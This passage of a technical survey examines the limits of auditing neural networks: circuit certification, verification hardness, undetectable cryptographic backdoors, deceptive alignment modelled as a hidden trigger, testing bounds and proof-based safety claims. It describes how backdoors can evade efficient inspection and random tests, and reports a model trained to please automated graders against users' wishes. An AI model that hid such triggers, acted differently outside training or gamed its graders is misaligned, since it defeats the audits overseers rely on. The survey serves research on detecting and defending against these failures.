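Either way, the auditor has to test the edited network itself rather than infer from a circuit's accuracy that removing it will stop the behaviour. If another sufficient circuit remains, the auditor should repeat the test after any further training.

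### Certified stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy for circuits that change when the auditor adds or removes a few examples. Their method works with any circuit-finding tool:

1. Make many random subsets of the example dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the tool on each subset.
3. Certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the results, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than a share τ.
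4. Leave out every other component as undecided.

Each certificate covers a number r of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

Edits to r examples can change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r, because a random subset omits all r of them with probability p^r, and the edits then make no difference. For image models, Anani and colleagues normally use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. One edit can lower a share of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst. The component keeps its majority, so the edit cannot reverse the decision, although a new run might count the component as undecided.

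Certifying more edits requires deleting more data. With τ = 0.95, a certificate for 59 edits needs p = 0.99, so each run uses only about 1% of the examples. The method estimates the shares from 1,000 random subsets, and its guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence. Anani and colleagues reused calculations to keep the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single run.

Leaving out undecided components also made the circuits smaller. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit matched the ordinary one's 100% accuracy with 58% fewer connections. In an image classifier, certified circuits were 52% smaller and raised accuracy from 83% to 95%. Many of the omitted neurons responded to things that often appear alongside the target object, such as hands and wrists in pictures of watches.

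The certificate applies to the tool's choices, so it addresses unstable searches but doesn't address non-identifiability. In the example with g, h and r, the greedy search that removes r first, then g, returns {t, h, output} for every set of inputs that contain the trigger. The method would certify h as part of the circuit and g as outside it, even though g can produce the harmful output on its own. A different removal order could give an equally stable certificate for g.

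The certificate also does not prove that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour on new inputs. Hadad and colleagues' method provides a guarantee of this kind for small regions of inputs, but it does not guarantee that another dataset would lead to the same circuit. Anani and colleagues themselves warn that people could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

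## Worst cases, trained networks and hidden mechanisms

The hardness theorems for audit queries concern the worst case. Their proofs build networks that encode friendship lists or logical formulas, and nobody trains such networks for practical use. The main objection to the theorems is therefore that real networks are easier to audit.

Whether that is true depends partly on where the network comes from:

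| Kind of hardness | Source of the network | What a hardness result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Any network of a given type | A fast method that always works |
| Average-case | A random draw from a stated distribution | A fast method that works on most draws |
| Smoothed | Any network, plus small random noise on its weights | A method that is fast on average over the noise, whatever the original network |
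| Adversarial | Someone who wants the audit to fail | A fast method that works against that opponent |

An ordinary trained network fits none of these rows exactly. Nobody can write down the distribution of networks that training produces, and most developers are not trying to defeat an audit.

### The argument from structure

The objection rests on three premises:

1. Training gives networks structure.
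2. This structure makes audit queries easier.
3. Auditors have methods that can exploit it.

There is good evidence that training creates structure. A trained language model predicts new text far better than a network with random weights, and it could not do this if it had only memorised its training data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) equates structure with compressibility, meaning that a system has structure if a description of how it works is shorter than a record of what it does.

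A network can be highly structured in this sense and still be hard to audit. In the clause-counting networks from Wurm's proof, a short rule describes all the weights and every unit has an obvious purpose, but the networks are hard to verify because the formulas they encode can be hard to solve.

SAT solvers provide the best-known evidence that some kinds of structure make hard problems easier to solve. They regularly solve chip and software verification formulas with millions of variables. Yet a random 3-SAT formula with only several hundred variables can be too hard for them if it has about 4.27 clauses per variable. Researchers have no complete theory of why the verification formulas are easy.

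A problem can also have structure that a solver cannot use. For example, a formula can encode the claim that 51 guests each have their own room in a hotel with 50 rooms. People see at once that this is impossible. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that for resolution, the kind of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, the number of steps needed to refute such formulas grows exponentially with the number of rooms.

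Output verification is easier when few neurons are unstable, meaning active on some permitted inputs and inactive on others. If a network has a million ReLU units but only 20 are unstable, a verifier must consider at most 2^20 (about a million) combinations of active units. Quick calculations can often prove that a neuron is stable, so an auditor can check whether a particular query involves few unstable neurons. Smaller regions of inputs leave fewer neurons unstable, which is one reason verifiers do best on claims about small changes to a single input.

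Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, notes that verification competitions show continuing progress, but also that some benchmarks are much harder than others. The 2022 competition included verifying how VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, responds to small changes in an image's pixels. Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,900 times as many weights, and someone auditing a language model would usually want to cover much more than small changes to one prompt.

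Audits of models with planted behaviours test the objection more directly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model whose hidden objective was to give answers that the automated graders used in training would score highly, even when users would not want those answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. In AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, an automated auditor did best with tools that generate varied prompts, although tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped.

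These audits show that people and programs can find some planted behaviours in large trained models. They do not show that the hard queries are easy on those models, because the auditors only had to describe a behaviour, not find its smallest circuit or prove that the model had no other hidden behaviours. The auditors also had good reason to expect that there was something to find.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that the evidence so far counts against benign structure, because general-purpose heuristics for finding circuits do not seem to benefit from it. That evidence is not strong, since the hotel example shows that a method can fail on a very regular problem. Still, the reply leaves the objection's last premise unsupported. An auditor relying on benign structure needs to say what the structure is and check that the network has it, as with unstable neurons.

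### Random noise on the weights

One version of the objection is that hard networks might depend on exact coincidences among their weights. Training would almost never produce such coincidences, because it starts from random weights and processes examples in random order. If so, adding a little noise to a hard network should make it easy.

This does happen with the simplex method for linear programming. The method takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that it takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the numbers. The third row in the table above comes from their approach, smoothed analysis.

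Soltanalian proves that noise has no such general effect on output verification. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independent for each weight and bias. The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits in its weights and 1/σ for every starting network.

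The result holds even for simple networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, weights and biases between −1 and 1, and at most three inputs to each hidden unit. The noise level is σ = 2^−11, or about 0.0005.

The proof again uses a network that adds 1/3 to its output for each true clause of a 3-SAT formula. With 600 clauses, the highest possible output is 200 if all of them can be true together, and about 199.7 if the best assignment makes one clause false. The usual version of this argument relies on that difference, which noise on the network's thousands of weights and biases could easily hide.

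Soltanalian therefore starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment makes more than 90% of the clauses true. With 600 clauses, the highest output is then either 200 or at most 180, and the verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 190. On average, the noise shifts the output by no more than about 5, even on the input where it matters most. The probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^−75.

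Both the gap and the total effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the same σ works for networks of every size. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. The algorithm would build the network, add the noise and run the verifier, stopping if the verifier took 100 times longer than expected.

In simulations, Soltanalian joined up to 128 small networks together and measured how much noise the proof's guarantee could tolerate. When every small network contributed to the gap, the tolerable noise stayed near 0.0011. When only one did, the tolerable noise fell from about 0.0012 for a single network to 0.0000085 for 128. The objection about fragility therefore holds for some hard instances but not others.

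The starting network is still a worst case, so the theorem does not show that trained networks are hard to verify. Soltanalian notes that verification could be fast for networks with few inputs, few unstable neurons or wide safety margins produced by training. But random variation in the weights cannot by itself guarantee fast verification.

### Mechanisms hidden on purpose

The argument from structure also assumes that nobody has tried to make the network hard to audit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain a backdoor that no efficient inspection can detect. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Goldwasser and colleagues. Average-case evidence from ordinary networks gives no assurance against such a backdoor, because the person hiding it chooses the network.

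Christiano and colleagues therefore study an easier task for the defender, who sees one input at a time while the network is running and decides whether that input is a trigger. The defender does not have to decide whether the network has a backdoor, or to find the trigger as an auditor does in trigger detection.

They define the task as a two-player game about functions that output 0 or 1. Both players know the allowed class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

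1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger.
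5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is correct for f, and rejecting is correct for f*.

The defender has a complete description of the function and can run it on random inputs. The defender would win half the time by guessing. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise the defender could face two cases that no method can tell apart. Suppose that each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that outputs 1 only on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always receive a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an input on which it outputs 0.

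### Rare triggers and the VC dimension

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. For example, rules of the form "output 1 for every number above t" have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either output, but they cannot output 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger.

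Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence the defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε)),

where d is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and not otherwise.

If d = 1,000, there are 1,000 inputs on which the class can produce any pattern of outputs. Suppose the attacker uses only these inputs and gives them random outputs. Flipping the output on the trigger then changes the function on one input in 1,000. The new pattern is as likely as the old one, so the defender can only guess whether the output was flipped.

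If the attacker may change at most one input in a million, the defender can do much better:

1. Draw about 200,000 random inputs and record the function's outputs. The chance that any of these inputs is one the attacker changed is at most 20%.
2. Use the recorded outputs to predict the output on the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat this many times with new random inputs, and take the majority prediction.
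4. Reject if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual output.

With d = 1,000, the proof guarantees that this method wins about 98.5% of the time. Rarer backdoors are easier to detect in this game, because a very rare exception has to differ more from what the defender would expect based on the rest of the function.

However, the prediction step can take exponential time. A polynomial-time defense exists if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples.

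### Decision trees and logic circuits

For decision trees, the defender does not need to learn anything. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows a branch for 0 or 1 until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2^−k of them reach a given leaf at depth k.

Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change the output on at most a 2^−60 fraction of inputs. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the backdoored tree. Every input that matches the trigger on the bits checked along either path reaches the same two leaves, so its output changes too. These inputs make up at least a 2^−(a+b) fraction of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 60.

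A random trigger reaches depth 30 or more in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. In the backdoored tree, it therefore almost always reaches a leaf deeper than 30. The defender only has to follow the suspect input through the tree and reject it if it reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function computes its output. Such defences may be harder to find for other classes. For logical formulas, rejecting every input that gives some gate an unusual combination of values does not always work. Thomas Read found a formula with a single trigger in which every gate receives every combination on at least an eighth of all inputs, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any one gate. An auditor who looks for neurons that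 are almost never active could miss a hazardous mechanism for the same reason.

If two cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size. (A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, whereas "circuit" elsewhere in this text means part of a neural network.) The first assumption is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that programs can be obfuscated efficiently, so that no fast method can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, a polynomial-time defender cannot do noticeably better than guessing, even if the trigger is the only one of the 2^n inputs on which the output changes.

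With unlimited time, the defender would win almost every round of that game, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially. The full description therefore contains enough information to expose the trigger, but no efficient method can extract it. The same holds for deep ReLU networks in general, because ReLU units can imitate logic gates. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth.

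They are interested in the game because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. Here f corresponds to a fully cooperative model, f* to a deceptive one, and the trigger to an input that lacks the signs of training. The comparison is imperfect because a deceptive model's trigger need not be random. A defence based on learning is also less convincing against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process could have produced the deception.

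Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but they consider it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in a looser sense. An auditor may also have more than the weights. In Christiano and colleagues' proof, a defender who knew the secret key used to construct the backdoored function could easily detect the trigger. Training records might similarly help an auditor of a real model, and the three successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 exercise had the training data.

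### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

With obfuscation, someone can build a network whose workings nobody can efficiently uncover. A separate question is whether surprising behaviour can arise in a network without any explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers informally proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

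It concerns reversible circuits, which are Boolean circuits in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

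- for every C with property P, there is some π of polynomial length for which V(C, π) = 1
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The advice plays the part of an explanation, and V checks it.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle of its inputs. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^−n of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

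(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, about 1,024 of the roughly one million inputs should produce such an output, and the probability that none does is about 10^−445. Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that a short piece of advice can point out.

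An earlier version used circuits with a single output bit and the property of always outputting 1. The Alignment Research Center abandoned it because many random circuits always give the same output, and because V could test a few random inputs and ignore the advice.

### Why 99% and not all

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. This is because any Boolean circuit D with n input bits and one output bit can be converted into a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The reversible circuit leaves everything unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input whose last block is all zeros keeps those zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the reversible circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. Deciding whether D never outputs 1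 is coNP-complete, like proving that no input triggers a harmful output.

The 1% allowance means that V does not have to settle every case. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2^−n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. Such a circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%, and V may be unable to distinguish the circuits that have P from those that don't. It can accept them all, because circuits with this much structure make up far less than 1% of random circuits.

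One could also apply the 99% requirement only to random circuits that lack property P. Hilton, one of the centre's researchers, points out that the two versions are equivalent if the share of random circuits with the property tends to zero, as it is expected to. Under an extra assumption, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows how to raise the 99% as close to 100% as desired. The computation needed to run V may then grow exponentially as the permitted share of errors shrinks, so this does not prove that NP = coNP.

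### Random neural networks

Neural networks are closer than reversible circuits to what an auditor examines, but random networks do not always behave like random functions. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) studied very wide random networks with suitably scaled weights. They found that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth increases if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian distribution. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU meets it only after subtracting 1/√(2π) from its output.

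The reason is how each layer changes the correlation between the network's values for two inputs. If this correlation starts at 0.5, three ReLU layers raise it to 0.61, 0.68 and then 0.74, and more layers bring it closer to 1. With the shifted ReLU, it falls to 0.43, 0.36 and then 0.29, and more layers bring it closer to 0. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives similar outputs for most inputs, so it is no great coincidence if it never produces a particular kind of output.

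Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The property meant to be rare is that no input of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. With these sizes, however, the property does not appear to be rare. There are 2^n such inputs, and each has a chance of about 2^−n of making all the outputs negative. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property, so V could not accept all of them while rejecting 99% of random networks. The property would be rare if it were instead that no such input makes the first n/2 outputs all negative.

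Their theorem also gives less independence than researchers have proved for reversible circuits, unless the network is exponentially wide. It applies to networks before training, but an auditor examines them after training.

### What the conjecture would mean for auditors

The Alignment Research Center is interested in the conjecture because of its implications for trained networks. A trained network's low error on its training data would be an outrageous coincidence in a random network, so by Gowers's principle the trained network's structure should contain a reason for it. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the centre might lose confidence that such explanations exist and change its research direction. Dunbar and Aaronson think a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and should be expected inside AI models.

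Even if the conjecture is true, an auditor might not be able to find the explanation, because the conjecture states only that good advice exists, not that a fast method can produce it. V accepts every circuit that has the property but may also accept some that lack it, so acceptance would not prove a safety claim. These errors are rare among random circuits, but an attacker could search for a network that V wrongly accepts. To guard against deliberately hidden mechanisms, V would need to be reliable in the adversarial case, which the conjecture does not cover.

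People may also be unable to understand the explanations. The centre wants explanations that a computer can use to estimate risks, and does not assume that they would make sense to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a different conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts" that no explanation could convey to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this field of research cannot succeed unless some version of the principle holds, but they do not argue that one does.

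### Whether the conjecture is true

The Alignment Research Center believes the conjecture, while *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans towards the view that it is false. If NP = coNP, a suitable V exists, so disproving the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. P versus NP is still open, so nobody has published an accepted refutation.

No proof is known either, and there may never be one. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Researchers might still find a specific V that appears to work.

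Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) proposed a related conjecture, the matching sampling principle, in *Competing with sampling*. It holds that for any computation with a random input, some method that analyses the computation's structure can estimate its average output at least as well as running it on random samples. A stronger version, in which the structural method always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor, was refuted in December 2026. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports the counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found. The original principle and the no-coincidence conjecture both remain open.

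## Safety claims without complete checking

Some researchers argue from hardness results that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system. The argument has four steps:

1. To assure that a system is safe, someone must prove that it never behaves hazardously on any input.
2. No fast method can decide this for every system.
3. So nobody can prove it for the systems that people build.
4. So nobody can assure that those systems are safe.

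The theorems support the claim that no fast method works for every system, but an auditor may still be able to prove a particular system safe. For example, if a network's output unit has a negative bias and all its incoming weights are zero, an auditor can see at once that the network never outputs 1.

For any alignment technique that preserves a model's capabilities, a theorem in *The Alignment Trap* (2025) constructs a model with a cryptographic backdoor that survives the technique and is hard to detect. Every such technique therefore fails on some model, but this does not mean that it fails on models produced by ordinary training.

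In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) concludes more cautiously from similar results that no general procedure can certify alignment across open-ended conditions of use. Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, but argues that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. This is true of a method meant to certify any system, but a developer needs a guarantee for only one system and can design that system to be easier to check.

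The demand for proof is also open to question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) agrees that safety research must give evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent, even when someone tries to provoke it. But it treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, a weaker standard than proof.

### Unbounded machines and finite networks

Some versions of the argument rely on undecidability instead of hardness. A prominent example, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), uses Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

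We can extend any program so that it does something harmful after it finishes. The extended program causes harm exactly when the original stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

This proof requires machines with unlimited memory and running time, which deployed networks do not have. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide the safety of any fixed, finite system. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, likewise treats NP-hardness as the limit that matters for deployed language models, because these models cannot simulate every possible program.

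Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite hardware does not solve the problem, citing Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether it is true in all finite structures. But this theorem covers structures of every finite size at once. If an auditor considers only machines with at most a petabyte of memory, there are enormously many cases, but still a finite number.

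The same paper states that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some safety properties of a single finite system cannot be verified in sub-exponential time. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, not sub-exponential ones like the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026.

Undecidability matters more in practice for systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will keep a safety property. The proof again assumes unlimited memory, but even for finite systems a certificate covers only one version, so the developer has to repeat the check after each change and keep the new version switched off until the check is complete.

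### What a verifier can give up

Output verification is coNP-complete, so unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for every network and every set of inputs. The developer has to give up at least one of these properties, and that choice determines which safety claims they can make.

| Given up | Typical method | Resulting claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Exact verifier | "No permitted input gives a hazardous output", if the run finishes |
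| Completeness | Fast calculation of outer limits | The same claim for some networks, and no verdict for others |
| Generality | Verification of selected regions | "No small change to these 1,000 images gives a hazardous output" |
| Soundness | Testing | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs like those tested give a hazardous output" |

Interval bound propagation is incomplete, meaning that it can fail to certify a true claim, although it never certifies a false one. It calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference plus 0.5. The output is always 0.5, but the method treats the two units as if they could vary separately, so it gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5 and cannot certify that the output is positive.

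Agarwal tested this method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The method certified a region covering 49% of this square, but not the whole square. Agarwal presents the result as confirmation of the trade-off. However, 32 hidden units divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so linear programming could quickly determine exactly whether the claim holds for the whole square. The claim may also be false, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, and no sound verifier should certify a false claim.

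Restricting the inputs does not necessarily make verification fast either, since the hard networks in Soltanalian's proof already have inputs between 0 and 1.

Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which property the developer gave up and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover. In 2023, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, based on an internal set of test prompts. The figure was accurate for those prompts but gave no guarantee about the model's behaviour on others.

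### Testing alone

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)^N. When all N tests succeed, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion uses, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
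| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column supports Großmann's reply to people who consider approximate alignment good enough. Even a very small failure rate leads to many failures in a widely used system, and some failures can spread to other systems. How much this matters depends on the harm each failure could cause. Three thousand mistakes in a billion uses may be acceptable for a spell checker, but not for a system that could help someone build a weapon.

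The 3/N limit applies only if the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use, the tester recognises every failure, and the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. More tests or a higher confidence level would not help against a user who deliberately chooses unusual inputs. A secret trigger of 20 tokens would almost certainly never appear in a random test, but the person who planted it could use it every time.

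Repeated testing has a similar weakness. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of systems in which version t handles the inputs 0 to t correctly and fails on all larger ones. If the tests for version t are exactly the inputs 0 to t, every version gets a perfect score despite being unsafe. This construction relies on knowing the tests in advance. Random tests drawn after the developer has finalized the version would probably catch any failure that is common in use.

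*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many examples are needed to prove that a model is correct on every input. A set of examples is sufficient if every model in a given class that matches the target on those examples also matches it on every input.

A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. Suppose a network of s threshold gates, with at least two layers and n input bits, computes the right function. To rule out every incorrect network with up to s + 1 gates and the same number of layers, an auditor needs all 2^n possible inputs as examples. This is because an extra gate can detect one input and reverse the output there, which gives 2^n altered networks that are each wrong on a different input. Each example rules out only one of them. For 50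 input bits, the auditor would need about 10^15 examples. A similar result holds for transformers with one extra attention head and six extra numbers at each position.

An auditor who accepts a fixed error rate needs far fewer examples than complete checking requires, but for a network with 50 binary inputs, an error rate of 0.1% allows mistakes on about a trillion input combinations.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained 150 transformers to check additions of two ten-bit numbers. All passed extensive checks during training, but ten made mistakes on new pairs of numbers, with a median of five mistakes each. No two of the ten shared a mistake. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed all ten models, but random sampling would have needed 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing the same.

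These limits apply to auditors who see only examples. Someone who can read the weights might notice an extra gate.

### Certificates from the developer

A developer can supply information that makes a system easier to check. Short proofs of safety probably do not exist for every safe network, but the developer needs one only for their own network and can choose a design that allows such a proof.

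*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines claims that a system can do without some of its inputs. A set of inputs is sufficient if any two permitted cases that agree on those inputs lead to the same decision. Simas studied a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 distinct images not used in training, 11 blocks were sufficient. But when Simas permitted all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) combinations of values, 15 blocks were necessary. For each of the four additional blocks, a pair of inputs shows why the classifier needs it. One pair differs only in the top-left block but gets different labels.

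Simas could check all the combinations because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf covers a simple set of values and gives one label. For example, a tree with two blocks might have three leaves:

- If block 1 is 0 or 1, the label is "three".
- If block 1 is 2 or 3 and block 2 is 0, 1 or 2, the label is "eight".
- If block 1 is 2 or 3 and block 2 is 3, the label is "three".

To check whether block 2 is necessary, the auditor looks for two leaves that have different labels but share a value of block 1. The last two leaves do, so the classifier needs block 2. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 499,500 pairs to compare, regardless of the number of possible inputs. If the auditor instead receives the classifier in the form of an arbitrary logic circuit, checking whether even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

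Whether the classifier needs 11 or 15 blocks depends on how people use it. Many of the 4.3 billion combinations look nothing like a digit. If the classifier receives only scanned digits, 11 blocks may be enough, although the evidence covers only 510 images. If anyone can submit any combination of values, the classifier needs 15.

A sound certificate can also have conditions that often fail for the inputs an attacker might choose. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a certificate for how edits to a text affect its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the system. The certificate is valid whenever a certain inequality holds, which in tests was the case for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short adversarial queries.

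Gumbau Mezquita discusses a stricter arrangement in which an AI system must attach a safety proof to each action. Checking can then be fast, but the system cannot take a safe action if its proof is too long. Großmann also points to a difficulty with Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a verifier with a safety specification and a world model. Its guarantees depend on a correct specification and world model, and an accurate model of an open, changing environment is hard to build.

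### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. Suppose a ReLU network has 50 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and no negative weights. Changing an input from 0 to 1 can never lower the output, so the output is highest when every input is 1. Running the network once with every input set to 1 therefore gives an upper limit on the output for all 2^50 input combinations.

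Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tested this idea on a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work, and ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the results. The researchers wrote several proofs of lower bounds on the model's accuracy.

| Proof | Length | Guaranteed accuracy |
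|---|---|---|
| Check every input | Very long | The true accuracy |
| Use the model's structure | In between | In between |
| State that accuracy cannot be negative | Almost none | 0% |

Among the proofs that used structure, those that used more of it were shorter for the same guarantee, or gave a better guarantee for the same length. This supports the idea that a short proof with a strong guarantee captures how the model works. But even in this small model, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees.

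ARC attributes the loss to the many small interactions inside a network. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each interaction it does not calculate exactly. Suppose an output is the sum of a main term, equal to 10, and 1,000 small terms that each lie between −0.02 and 0.02. In the worst case, the small terms add up to −20, so these limits alone cannot prove that the output is positive. But if the small terms are independent and evenly spread over that range, their sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.37, so the output is almost certainly positive.

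ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal because a proof would have to show that the small terms do not add up to a large effect. It is often hard to prove that this kind of structure is absent. Mathematicians face the same problem with π, whose digits look random although nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often.

### Heuristic explanations

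ARC proposes replacing the proof with a heuristic explanation, an estimate that assumes parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a relationship. In the example with 1,000 small terms, the estimate would treat the terms as independent and predict a positive output. It would change if someone showed that the terms are all negative on certain inputs. For the transformer that finds the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

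To compare explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both parts are measured in bits, and a good explanation has a low total. An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs and a seemingly random arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. It outputs "true" on all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

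| Features noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

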